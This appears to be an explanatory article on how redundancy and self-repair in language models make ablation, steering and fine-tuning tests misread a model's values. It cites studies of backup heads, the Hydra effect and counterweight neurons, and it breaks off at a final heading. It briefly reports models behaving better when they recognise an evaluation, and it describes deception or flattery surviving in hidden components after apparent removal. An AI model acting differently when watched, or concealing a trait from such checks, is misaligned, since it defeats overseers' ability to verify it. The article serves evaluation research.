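# How redundancy misleads ablation, steering and fine-tuning tests of a model's values

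## What do ablation, steering and fine-tuning comparisons measure?

Ablation, steering and fine-tuning comparisons test whether a language model holds a value. A value here is a stable tendency in what the model does or favours, such as telling the truth or refusing harmful requests. Evaluators measure it with a behavioural score, such as the share of test prompts the model answers honestly. In ablation, they remove part of the model and check whether the score falls. In steering, they push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction and check whether the score rises. In a fine-tuning comparison, they compare the model's scores before and after fine-tuning.

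Suppose a team trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside a model's original ones, on examples of honest answers. The finished model answers honestly on 93% of the test prompts. To check that the adapter is responsible, the team switches it off, runs the prompts again and gets 92%. The team has learned that the adapter adds little to a model that was already honest on these prompts. The small drop is not evidence that the model lacks honesty, since it still answers honestly on most of the prompts without the adapter.

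Evaluators look inside models partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What there is to remove

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, known as an MLP, which works on each position separately. None of these components overwrites what came before it. Each computes a list of numbers and adds it to a running total, the residual stream. Barez,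 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers and the other terms are what the heads and neurons of each layer have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The model reads its next token off the final total.

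Deleting one term from this sum is the obvious way to test what it contributes, but deletion also changes the later terms, because each layer computes its addition from the total so far. Sometimes these changes partly undo the deletion, though researchers have shown this mostly for factual recall and name completion, not for values. Two components can also add much the same thing.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which yields a base model. They then train it further, for example to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The starting model in a comparison is the model as it was just before the training under test, so it may already have had much of this further training. Some papers still call it a base model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, label as "base" a version of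 the Qwen model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, use "base model" for all 18 of their starting models, though 14 are instruction-tuned. This label does little harm when the comparison uses a mathematics benchmark, but it can do a lot when the comparison tests a value. An instruction-tuned model may well refuse harmful requests already, and subtracting its score leaves those refusals out of the result.

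### Adapters and directions

The adapter in the honesty example would probably be of the kind that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, $W_0$, and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer now uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before, and all the changes made by training are in $BA$. After training, developers can keep $BA$ separate or merge it by adding it to $W_0$ and storing only the sum. Subtracting $BA$ from the merged matrix recovers $W_0$.

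A component can also be a direction. The residual stream at any position is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and researchers look for a direction in that space along which behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that governs refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the model's answer, then kept the direction that worked best on 32 further prompts of each kind.

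With a direction $r$ in hand there are two things to do with it. An experimenter can add it to the activations $x$, usually scaled by some strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

This is steering. Or the experimenter can project it out:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, and $\hat{r}^\top x$ is the distance that $x$ extends along that direction. The formula subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along the direction. In two dimensions, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Projecting out is therefore an ablation whose target is a direction. In practice, Arditi and colleagues add the direction at only one layer but project it out at every layer, so the two operations are not exact opposites.

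### Three subtractions

Write $S$ for the behavioural score, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. The tests are then:

$$\text{ablation effect of } c = S(\text{model}) - S(\text{model without } c)$$

$$\text{steering effect of } v = S(\text{model with } v \text{ added}) - S(\text{model})$$

$$\text{fine-tuning difference} = S(\text{fine-tuned model}) - S(\text{starting model})$$

The ablation formula is essentially the one Barez and colleagues give for the effect of an intervention. In their version, the experimenter replaces the component's activations with reference values while the rest of the computation runs as normal. Running the model "without $c$" therefore requires choosing a reference value, which may be zero, an average, or whatever the component produced on another prompt, and different choices can give different effects.

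Ablation, steering and fine-tuning comparisons all measure a part's marginal contribution, $S(\text{rest} + \text{part}) - S(\text{rest})$. The rest is the damaged model in ablation, the intact model in steering and the starting model in a fine-tuning comparison. The subtraction removes whatever the rest achieves by itself, so a model whose honesty score rises from 92% to 93% gets the same result as one whose score rises from 7% to 8%, although the two are not equally honest.

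Ablating a whole LoRA adapter is the same test as comparing the model before and after fine-tuning with that adapter. Switching the adapter off sets $BA$ to zero in every matrix it touches, which leaves only the starting model's weights, $W_0$. The ablation effect therefore equals the fine-tuning difference by construction. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), a study of safety training, makes use of this. The training method needs the original model as a fixed reference, and the researchers get it by disabling the adapter instead of loading a second model. A team that presents an adapter ablation and a before-and-after comparison as two findings that agree has counted the same result twice.

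The identity holds only if training changed nothing outside the adapter, and if the adapter is still separate or the team restores the original weights. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), the researchers trained each model as a single adapter on a frozen copy of Mistral-7B, then merged the adapter into that copy for evaluation, so it could no longer be switched off. Subtracting $BA$ would recover the old weights up to rounding error, but reloading the stored copy would be safer. The frozen copy already had an earlier round of instruction-following training merged into its weights, so removing the ethics adapter would not restore the base model.

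Switching off part of an adapter measures what that part adds to the remaining parts, not what the whole adapter added to the starting model. Ward and colleagues trained a very small adapter on reasoning problems and then zeroed some of its pieces. With all the attention pieces gone, the model did worse than with the full adapter but still better than the starting model. With all the MLP pieces gone, it did worse than the starting model on one of three benchmarks. Removing some of the adapter hurt performance on that benchmark more than removing all of it would have, so the ablation did not simply take away a portion of what training had added. The remaining attention pieces had learned to work alongside the MLP pieces and had never been trained without them. Gröger and colleagues separated the average of what an adapter adds across inputs from the part that varies with the input, and removed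 one while keeping the other. This also measures what one part adds to the other.

### Level, increment and dependence

The word "effect" can refer to three different quantities. The level, $S(\text{model})$, is how strongly the present model shows the value. The increment is how much the training under test added. The dependence on a component is how much the model would lose without it. On a given set of prompts, a model has one level, one increment for each round of training, and one dependence for each component that could be removed.

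These can differ completely, as measurements by Ward and colleagues show. Their benchmarks test mathematics and science rather than values, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of values.

| Benchmark | Starting model | With adapter (level) | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 0.233 | 0.500 | 0.267 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.490 | 0.581 | 0.091 |
| MATH500 | 0.834 | 0.910 | 0.076 |

AIME has the largest increment and MATH500 the smallest, but ranking the benchmarks by level reverses the order. The three benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the ranking itself shouldn't be given much weight, but a reader who saw only the last column would mistake MATH500, the model's best benchmark, for its weakest. Ward and colleagues also report that their adapter recovers 86% of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH500. That percentage is a ratio of two increments (0.076 to 0.088), not a test score,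 and it doesn't reflect the 0.834 that the model scored before either kind of training.

Barez and colleagues call a set of components causally necessary for a behaviour if removing the set degrades the behaviour. They call it causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a different, corrupted run. Ablation tests necessity. If a component can produce honest answers on its own but another part of the model can too, the component is sufficient but not necessary, and the model's measured dependence on it may be close to zero.

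The central mistake is to report an increment or a dependence as if it were a level. For example, an evaluator might find that removing the honesty adapter changed nothing and conclude that the model isn't honest. The mistake is understandable, because evaluators often turn to internal tests when they distrust the level. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its plain score is inflated. But ablation, steering and fine-tuning comparisons each take the difference between two plain scores, and the same suspicion can inflate both, so even ablation doesn't avoid the problem just because it intervenes inside the model.

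The mistake produces two kinds of error. One is false absence, which means declaring that a model lacks a value it has. The honesty team makes this error if it records the one-point difference but leaves out the 92%. False absence usually wastes effort, such as by leading a team to retrain a model that was fine, but it can also mislead research, for instance by making it look as if only a special adapter could make a model honest.

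The other is false removal, which means declaring an unwanted trait gone when it remains. This can happen even when the measured effect is large. Say a model flatters its users on 60% of test prompts, and switching off an adapter brings that down to 35%. A report might fairly call the adapter a major source of the flattery because of this 25-point drop, but it would be wrong to call the flattery removed when the model still flatters users on 35% of prompts. False removal is harder to catch when a team finds a direction that drives a model's deception, retrains the model, and projects the direction out again to see whether any deception is left. The score doesn't change, so the team certifies that the deception is gone. But the score would also stay the same if the deception now came from some other component.

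False removal is the more dangerous of the two because it leads people to trust a model that they shouldn't. It also undermines one of the main reasons for internal testing. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal testing, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Reporting both raw scores next to every difference would expose both the flattery mistake and the honesty mistake. It would help less with the retrained deceiver if the model behaved well on the test prompts, because both scores would then be low. In that case, the team needs to know whether anything else in the model can still produce the deception, and they can't find that out by removing one direction.

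## Why can removing something that matters change nothing?

Removing a component can leave a behaviour almost unchanged if another component produces the same behaviour. Suppose components A and B can each make a model answer honestly on 90% of the test prompts, independently of the other. The model answers honestly if at least one of them works. With both running, it fails only where both fail, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of prompts, so it answers honestly on the other 99%.

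Switching off A lowers the score by 9 points, because B still works on 90% of prompts. Switching off B instead also lowers it by 9 points. An evaluator who ran only these two ablations might attribute 18 points to A and B together and look elsewhere for the other 81. But switching off both lowers the score by 99 points, to zero. This is 81 points more than the two single drops added together, and this excess is the interaction.

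Out of every 100 prompts, both components work on 81, only A works on 9, only B works on 9, and neither works on 1. Removing A changes the outcome only on the 9 prompts where only A works. More generally, if A works on a share $p$ of prompts and B on a share $q$, removing A lowers the success rate by $p(1-q)$, and the interaction is $pq$. A's measured importance therefore shrinks as B gets better, even if A stays the same.

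The result changes little if the two components don't fail independently. If they failed on exactly the same prompts, removing either one alone would cause no drop, and the interaction would be 90 points. If they never failed on the same prompt, removing either one alone would cause a 10-point drop, and the interaction would be 80 points.

### Four ways to score a component

Write $v(AB)$ for the score with both components running, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ for the score with only one of them running, and $v(\varnothing)$ for the score with neither. The rest of the model runs in all four cases, since an attention head can't answer a question without the rest of the network. These four scores give several measures of how much A matters:

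$$\text{leave-one-out}(A) = v(AB) - v(B)$$

$$\text{alone}(A) = v(A) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\text{interaction} = v(A) + v(B) - v(AB) - v(\varnothing)$$

A component's leave-one-out score is its ordinary ablation effect. For a pair of components, A and B, the interaction formula simplifies to the damage from removing both minus their two leave-one-out scores. It also equals A's effect when B is absent minus the damage from removing only A.

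The remaining measure is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Start with every component off and switch them on one at a time, noting how much each adds to the score when it joins. Then average over every possible order. With $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

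where $R$ runs over the orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $R$. A pair has only two orders. A adds its alone score if it goes first and its leave-one-out score if it goes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two.

The table gives these measures for the toy example and for three simpler pairs. The first three columns apply to each component separately.

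| Pair | Leave-one-out | Alone | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works on 90% of prompts | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.81 |
| Either is fully sufficient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each supplies half the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

If either of two copies can produce a behaviour by itself, ablating them one at a time shows no effect, even though the pair is responsible for the whole behaviour. Testing whether each copy is enough on its own finds both. When the behaviour needs both components, ablating them one at a time finds them, but testing each on its own doesn't. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for circuits, the networks of components behind a behaviour. Tests that corrupt parts of a working run can't recover every branch of an "OR" connection, where any one input is enough, and tests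 that restore parts of a corrupted run can't recover every branch of an "AND" connection, where all inputs are needed.

### Does averaging fix the problem?

Shapley values at least don't give a redundant component zero. They also add up to the whole score (0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99 in the toy example), whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.18. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that the two measures differ in general. Any given component comes last in one order out of $n$, and what it adds in those orders is its leave-one-out score. So

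$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{leave-one-out}(i) + \text{(contributions from all other orders)}$$

The second term covers everything the component adds to smaller groups, which a single ablation never measures. Leave-one-out scores can still equal Shapley values. When two components each supply half the score, each adds 0.5 whichever is added first, so the two measures agree. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore go too far when they conclude that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values if any component adds something to a smaller group. But the measures do differ when one component can stand in for another, which is the case that matters here.

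A Shapley value still doesn't show whether a component is redundant. It is 0.5 in three rows of the table, for components that duplicate each other, components whose effects add up, and components that work only together. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) makes this argument about whole models instead of parts of one. If two identical models can each do a job perfectly, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, yet an operator could retire either one without loss. The paper also simulates a group of three models: a strong model, a clone of it and a specialist. The clone got a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, though the specialist was the hardest to replace.

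In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) raise the same objection in statistics, where the question is which input variables a prediction needs. In their example, one variable affects the outcome only through two others. Its Shapley value is 1/3, even though it adds nothing once those two are known. They propose using a variable's smallest contribution across all groups instead of its average. That suits their purpose, but it wouldn't help an evaluator looking for a hidden copy. If either of two copies is enough to produce the behaviour, the smallest contribution of each is zero, so the method marks both as redundant even though removing both would destroy the behaviour.

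Averaging can still help find groups of components that matter. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored the 17,216 filters (pattern-detecting units) of Inception-v3, an image classifier. There were too many subsets to test them all, so the study sampled random orders in which to remove the filters. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy, but that result doesn't show whether those filters were useless or whether others compensated for their loss. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the approach to outputs with many parts, such as the pixels of a generated image, but it still averages marginal contributions.

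For a pair of components, reporting all four scores is better than reporting any single measure of credit, because they show whether the behaviour survives removing each component alone and removing both together.

### Overdetermination

An ablation applies what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. The philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory of causation on this idea in 1973. Philosophers have long known that the test fails under overdetermination, when an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the but-for test neither throw caused it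 to shatter.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought such cases made poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. An evaluator can't dismiss them as easily, because a redundant source of deception can still make a model deceive.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles these cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates it with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The definition's first two versions, from 2001 and 2005, allow us to suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match and then ask whether the lightning makes a difference. It does, because without the match the forest burns only if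 lightning strikes. The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. For a model, this means switching B off first and then measuring the drop when A is removed. In the toy example, the drop is 90 points instead of 9.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets one hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. The lightning did strike and the arsonist did drop the match, so neither counts as a cause by itself. Together they are the cause, and each is part of it. The corresponding experiment is a joint ablation. The same four scores cover both versions, so an evaluator doesn't need to choose between them.

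The stricter version also includes a measure of responsibility. For the fire, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates it as 1/2 each for the lightning and the match, the same as their Shapley values. If the fire had needed both, each would have a responsibility of 1, but their Shapley values would still be 1/2. So responsibility, unlike the Shapley value, distinguishes two copies from two parts that only work together.

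The case is different if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Philosophers call this preemption. To apply Halpern's test here, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still hadn't hit, the bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw was the cause. In a model, the equivalent test is to remove A while freezing B at the activity it had in the intact model, so that B can't compensate.

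Mueller classes the backup heads that researchers have found in language models as cases of preemption. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller expected that the effects of similar components would usually add up, so removing any one of them would have a measurable effect. If so, small effects like the 9 points in the toy example should be more common than exact zeros.

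Geneticists use the same remedy when they knock out two genes at once. Many human genes have a paralog, a related gene that arose by duplication and can sometimes do the same job. Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs*, knocked out about 400 such pairs in three lines of cancer cells. They found 24 pairs that strict single-gene screens had missed, in which losing both genes harmed the cells far more than the single losses predicted. Most pairs showed no such effect, so a single knockout that changes little is weak evidence of a hidden copy. A double knockout can also miss a hidden copy. In two pairs, the genes are described in the literature as covering for each other but showed no interaction, probably because these cells could live without the protein complex the genes belong to. Similarly, removing both sources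 of honesty from a model would have little visible effect on prompts where it had no reason to lie.

Dede and colleagues added the single effects on a logarithmic scale, which assumes that independent effects multiply. The choice of scale matters for models too. In the toy example, removing either component raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%, and removing both raises it to 100%. Each removal multiplies failures by ten, so the 81-point interaction on the percentage scale disappears on a logarithmic scale of failures. An evaluator who looked at the failure rate would also see that the 9-point drop was a tenfold increase in failures, and might not dismiss it as small. This doesn't help if either copy is sufficient alone, because then a single removal causes no failures.

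### What a null result can mean

Suppose an evaluator removes component A and the score doesn't change. At least five explanations are possible, and they have different implications for whether the model holds the value. Further tests on another component, B, can help tell them apart. The table shows how much each test would lower the score in an idealised case. The score is a margin, meaning how strongly the model favours the behaviour over the alternative, and it starts at 10. A negative drop means that the margin rises.

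| Explanation | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing A with B already off | Cost of removing A with B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a second active copy | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B is a dormant backup | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B is a counterweight | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| A is an adapter, and B produced the behaviour before training | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| A is irrelevant | depends on B | 0 | 0 |

Two active copies, A and B, are like two rocks that hit a target at the same time, when either would have been enough. Freezing B while removing A makes no difference, because B was already producing the behaviour. A dormant backup does nothing until A is gone, so freezing it reveals the full effect of losing A. In both cases the behaviour is more secure than ablating A alone suggests, which is desirable if the behaviour is honesty but not if it is deception.

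A counterweight instead offsets A while A is present. Suppose the rest of the model supplies a margin of 10, A adds 4, and B subtracts 4 in response to A. Removing A also ends B's subtraction, so the margin stays at 10. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair is really this kind of opposition stopping, and that nothing new switches on. An exact cancellation, as in the table, would be a coincidence, and a counterweight would more often hide only part of A's effect.

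The interaction is positive in this case even though B isn't a second source of the behaviour. Removing both components lowers the behaviour by 0, while removing each one alone lowers it by 0 and −4 (a rise of 4), so the interaction is 0 − (0 − 4) = 4. A positive interaction is therefore not enough to show that a model has a second copy. The evaluator also has to check that the behaviour falls when both components are off. Most evidence for backups and counterweights comes from name completion and factual tasks, so it is still uncertain how often either one protects a value such as honesty.

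Removing the honesty adapter lowered the score by only one point because the starting model already answered honestly, so nothing had to compensate for the adapter. The adapter may also have learned to produce honest answers, or it may have learned nothing relevant, and the middle columns of the table depend on which is true. The starting model's own score is enough for the evaluator to avoid wrongly concluding that the behaviour is absent, even without knowing what the adapter learned.

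The remaining possibility is that A really is irrelevant. This is the usual reading of a null result, and often the right one, but it is hard to establish. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activity, the same local influence on the output and an ablation effect of zero. They differ only after the main component is removed, and the paper's method looks for components that matter more once another is gone.

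Even then, the evaluator has to remove the right partner. If a model had three copies, each sufficient on its own, removing any one or two of them would change nothing, and only removing all three would have an effect. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In practice, an evaluator can show only that a component is irrelevant in the combinations they have tried.

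## Do language models compensate when a part is removed?

Researchers have found compensation in several families of language model, though it is usually partial. The best-mapped case is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two on 99.3% of prompts.

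Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and three heads near the end, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, far less than their role would suggest. Other heads were now promoting the correct name, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers.

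Gong and colleagues returned to this circuit in 2026, in a set-up where the intact margin was 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which is a large positive interaction. When the researchers removed the name movers but froze the backups at their normal activity, so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by 0.85 instead of 0.28. The plain ablation had therefore understated the loss by about two-thirds.

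The eight backup heads were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the margin. Their contribution rose to 1.68 once the name movers were removed. The number eight comes from a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two other heads, which push against the right name in the intact model, pushed less hard after the removal, and one of them began to support it. The 26 heads in the circuit are also not a complete list. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. If the list is incomplete for a one-word task in a small model, an evaluator shouldn't expect a complete list of the components behind honesty.

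### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation mixes what a component contributed with how the rest of the model responded to its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its own contribution disappears and every later component keeps its original activity. Its total effect is the ordinary ablation effect, in which the later components recompute. In symbols,

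$$\text{direct effect of } c = S(\text{model}) - S(\text{model without } c,\ \text{rest frozen})$$

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways a small total effect can arise. One component writes $x$ to the output and another responds to it. If the second component cancels whatever the first writes, it writes $-x$ while the first is working and nothing when the first is gone, so the output is zero both times. If the second component writes nothing while the first is working and $x$ when the first is gone, the output is $x$ both times. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, but the model produces the behaviour only in the second. The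 first case is the extreme form of a counterweight and the second is the extreme form of a dormant backup, and we can't tell them apart from the total effect alone.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a component should also disrupt any later components that use its output. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

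In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention heads of layer 18, and the heads of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLP layers responded differently. Many of them lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed.

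At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 2 logits directly, an ablation at that rate of repair registers only 0.6. The response was also predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the removed layer's direct effect to the compensation downstream explained 92% of the variance. (This measures how closely the points fit the line, not how much of the logit came back.)

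After removals in earlier layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but MLP layers did more of it after removals in deeper layers. After removals at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. The study's tightest result, at layer 23, is therefore evidence for counterweights. The idea that other heads take over the lost work fits the earlier layers better.

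Compensation doesn't require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused GPT-2 small to develop backups, and it may have contributed there, but the Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness even without dropout.

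### Compensation on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads rather than whole layers, and measured the effect on the next token in ordinary text rather than on narrow tasks involving names and facts. They tested models of several sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens of text for most of them. For each head, they looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

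On average, the repair was incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage. The amount of repair for a single head varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted what removal would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one simple explanation.

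Part of it doesn't come from any later head or neuron. Before a transformer reads off the next token, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S_0$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S_1$ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

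$$\text{change in logit} = \left(\frac{S_0}{S_1} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S_0}{S_1}\,(\text{direct effect})$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02. The logit then rises by 0.20 from the rescaling and falls by 0.51 (0.5 × 1.02) from the loss of the head. The net fall is 0.31, so normalisation alone has made up 0.19 of the 0.5.

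When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens. It was above 1 on 99% when they used an average and on all of them when they used zero. Setting the output of another head in the same model to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit even where the head had been helping. They estimate that normalisation contributes up to about 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

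The later MLP layers accounted for another part of the repair, as in the Chinchilla model, and Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed a head just before the last MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The most active neurons had often been suppressing the answer, and suppressed it less after the ablation. The neurons that contributed most to the repair also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an evaluator could not find one fixed backup and switch it off.

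Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation can still find the components that matter most. Researchers mapping a circuit need to know only whether a component belongs in it, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes 5 logits and a typical head contributes 0.01. If the model repairs 70% of the loss from removing the first head, the measured effect is still 1.5 logits, so that head still ranks far above the typical one. They add that the argument is weaker for borderline components and on narrow tasks where repair can be complete.

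The argument is sound for mapping circuits, but it is less reassuring for someone testing for a value, who usually wants to know whether a behaviour would survive without a component. A component can still top a ranking when its measured ablation effect is 70% too small, but that measurement badly understates what the component contributes.

### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. They also argue that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the removed component in the intact model.

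Deleting part of a model gives only one measurement, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on in response from one that responds in proportion to the change. Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention instead. They gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) pairs of statements that differed in one attribute, which made one true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a chosen dose, where +1 is the neuron's normal activity, −1 is its activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false.

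Ordinary ablations also give a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement instead of only removing the signal for "true". The same zero ablation would give different statements different doses, which may be one reason self-repair has looked so noisy.

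At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the correct verdict. They call this $E$ and fit it with a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \text{dose}$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and the gain is how strongly it responds to them. When the core supports the verdict more, a component with a positive gain also supports it more, and one with a negative gain supports it less. The paper calls the first a relay and the second a counterweight.

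Of the 81 later directions (mostly single neurons) that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere in the models.

A straight line was also not necessarily the best description of the 68 directions. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the new results better. The average response was smooth, with no sign of a threshold at which a component suddenly starts working. However, individual pairs of statements could still have thresholds,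 because averaging over several hundred pairs could hide them if they fell at different doses.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different interventions. The 4.5% comes from swapping the core's signal for the opposite one in tests of three example neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A swap puts something back into the residual stream, so the stream doesn't necessarily shrink. Ahmad and colleagues note that deletion does tend to shrink it, and that their result doesn't cover that case. The 30% figure is therefore still the relevant one for an evaluator who deletes a component.

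### Standing opposition or a backup?

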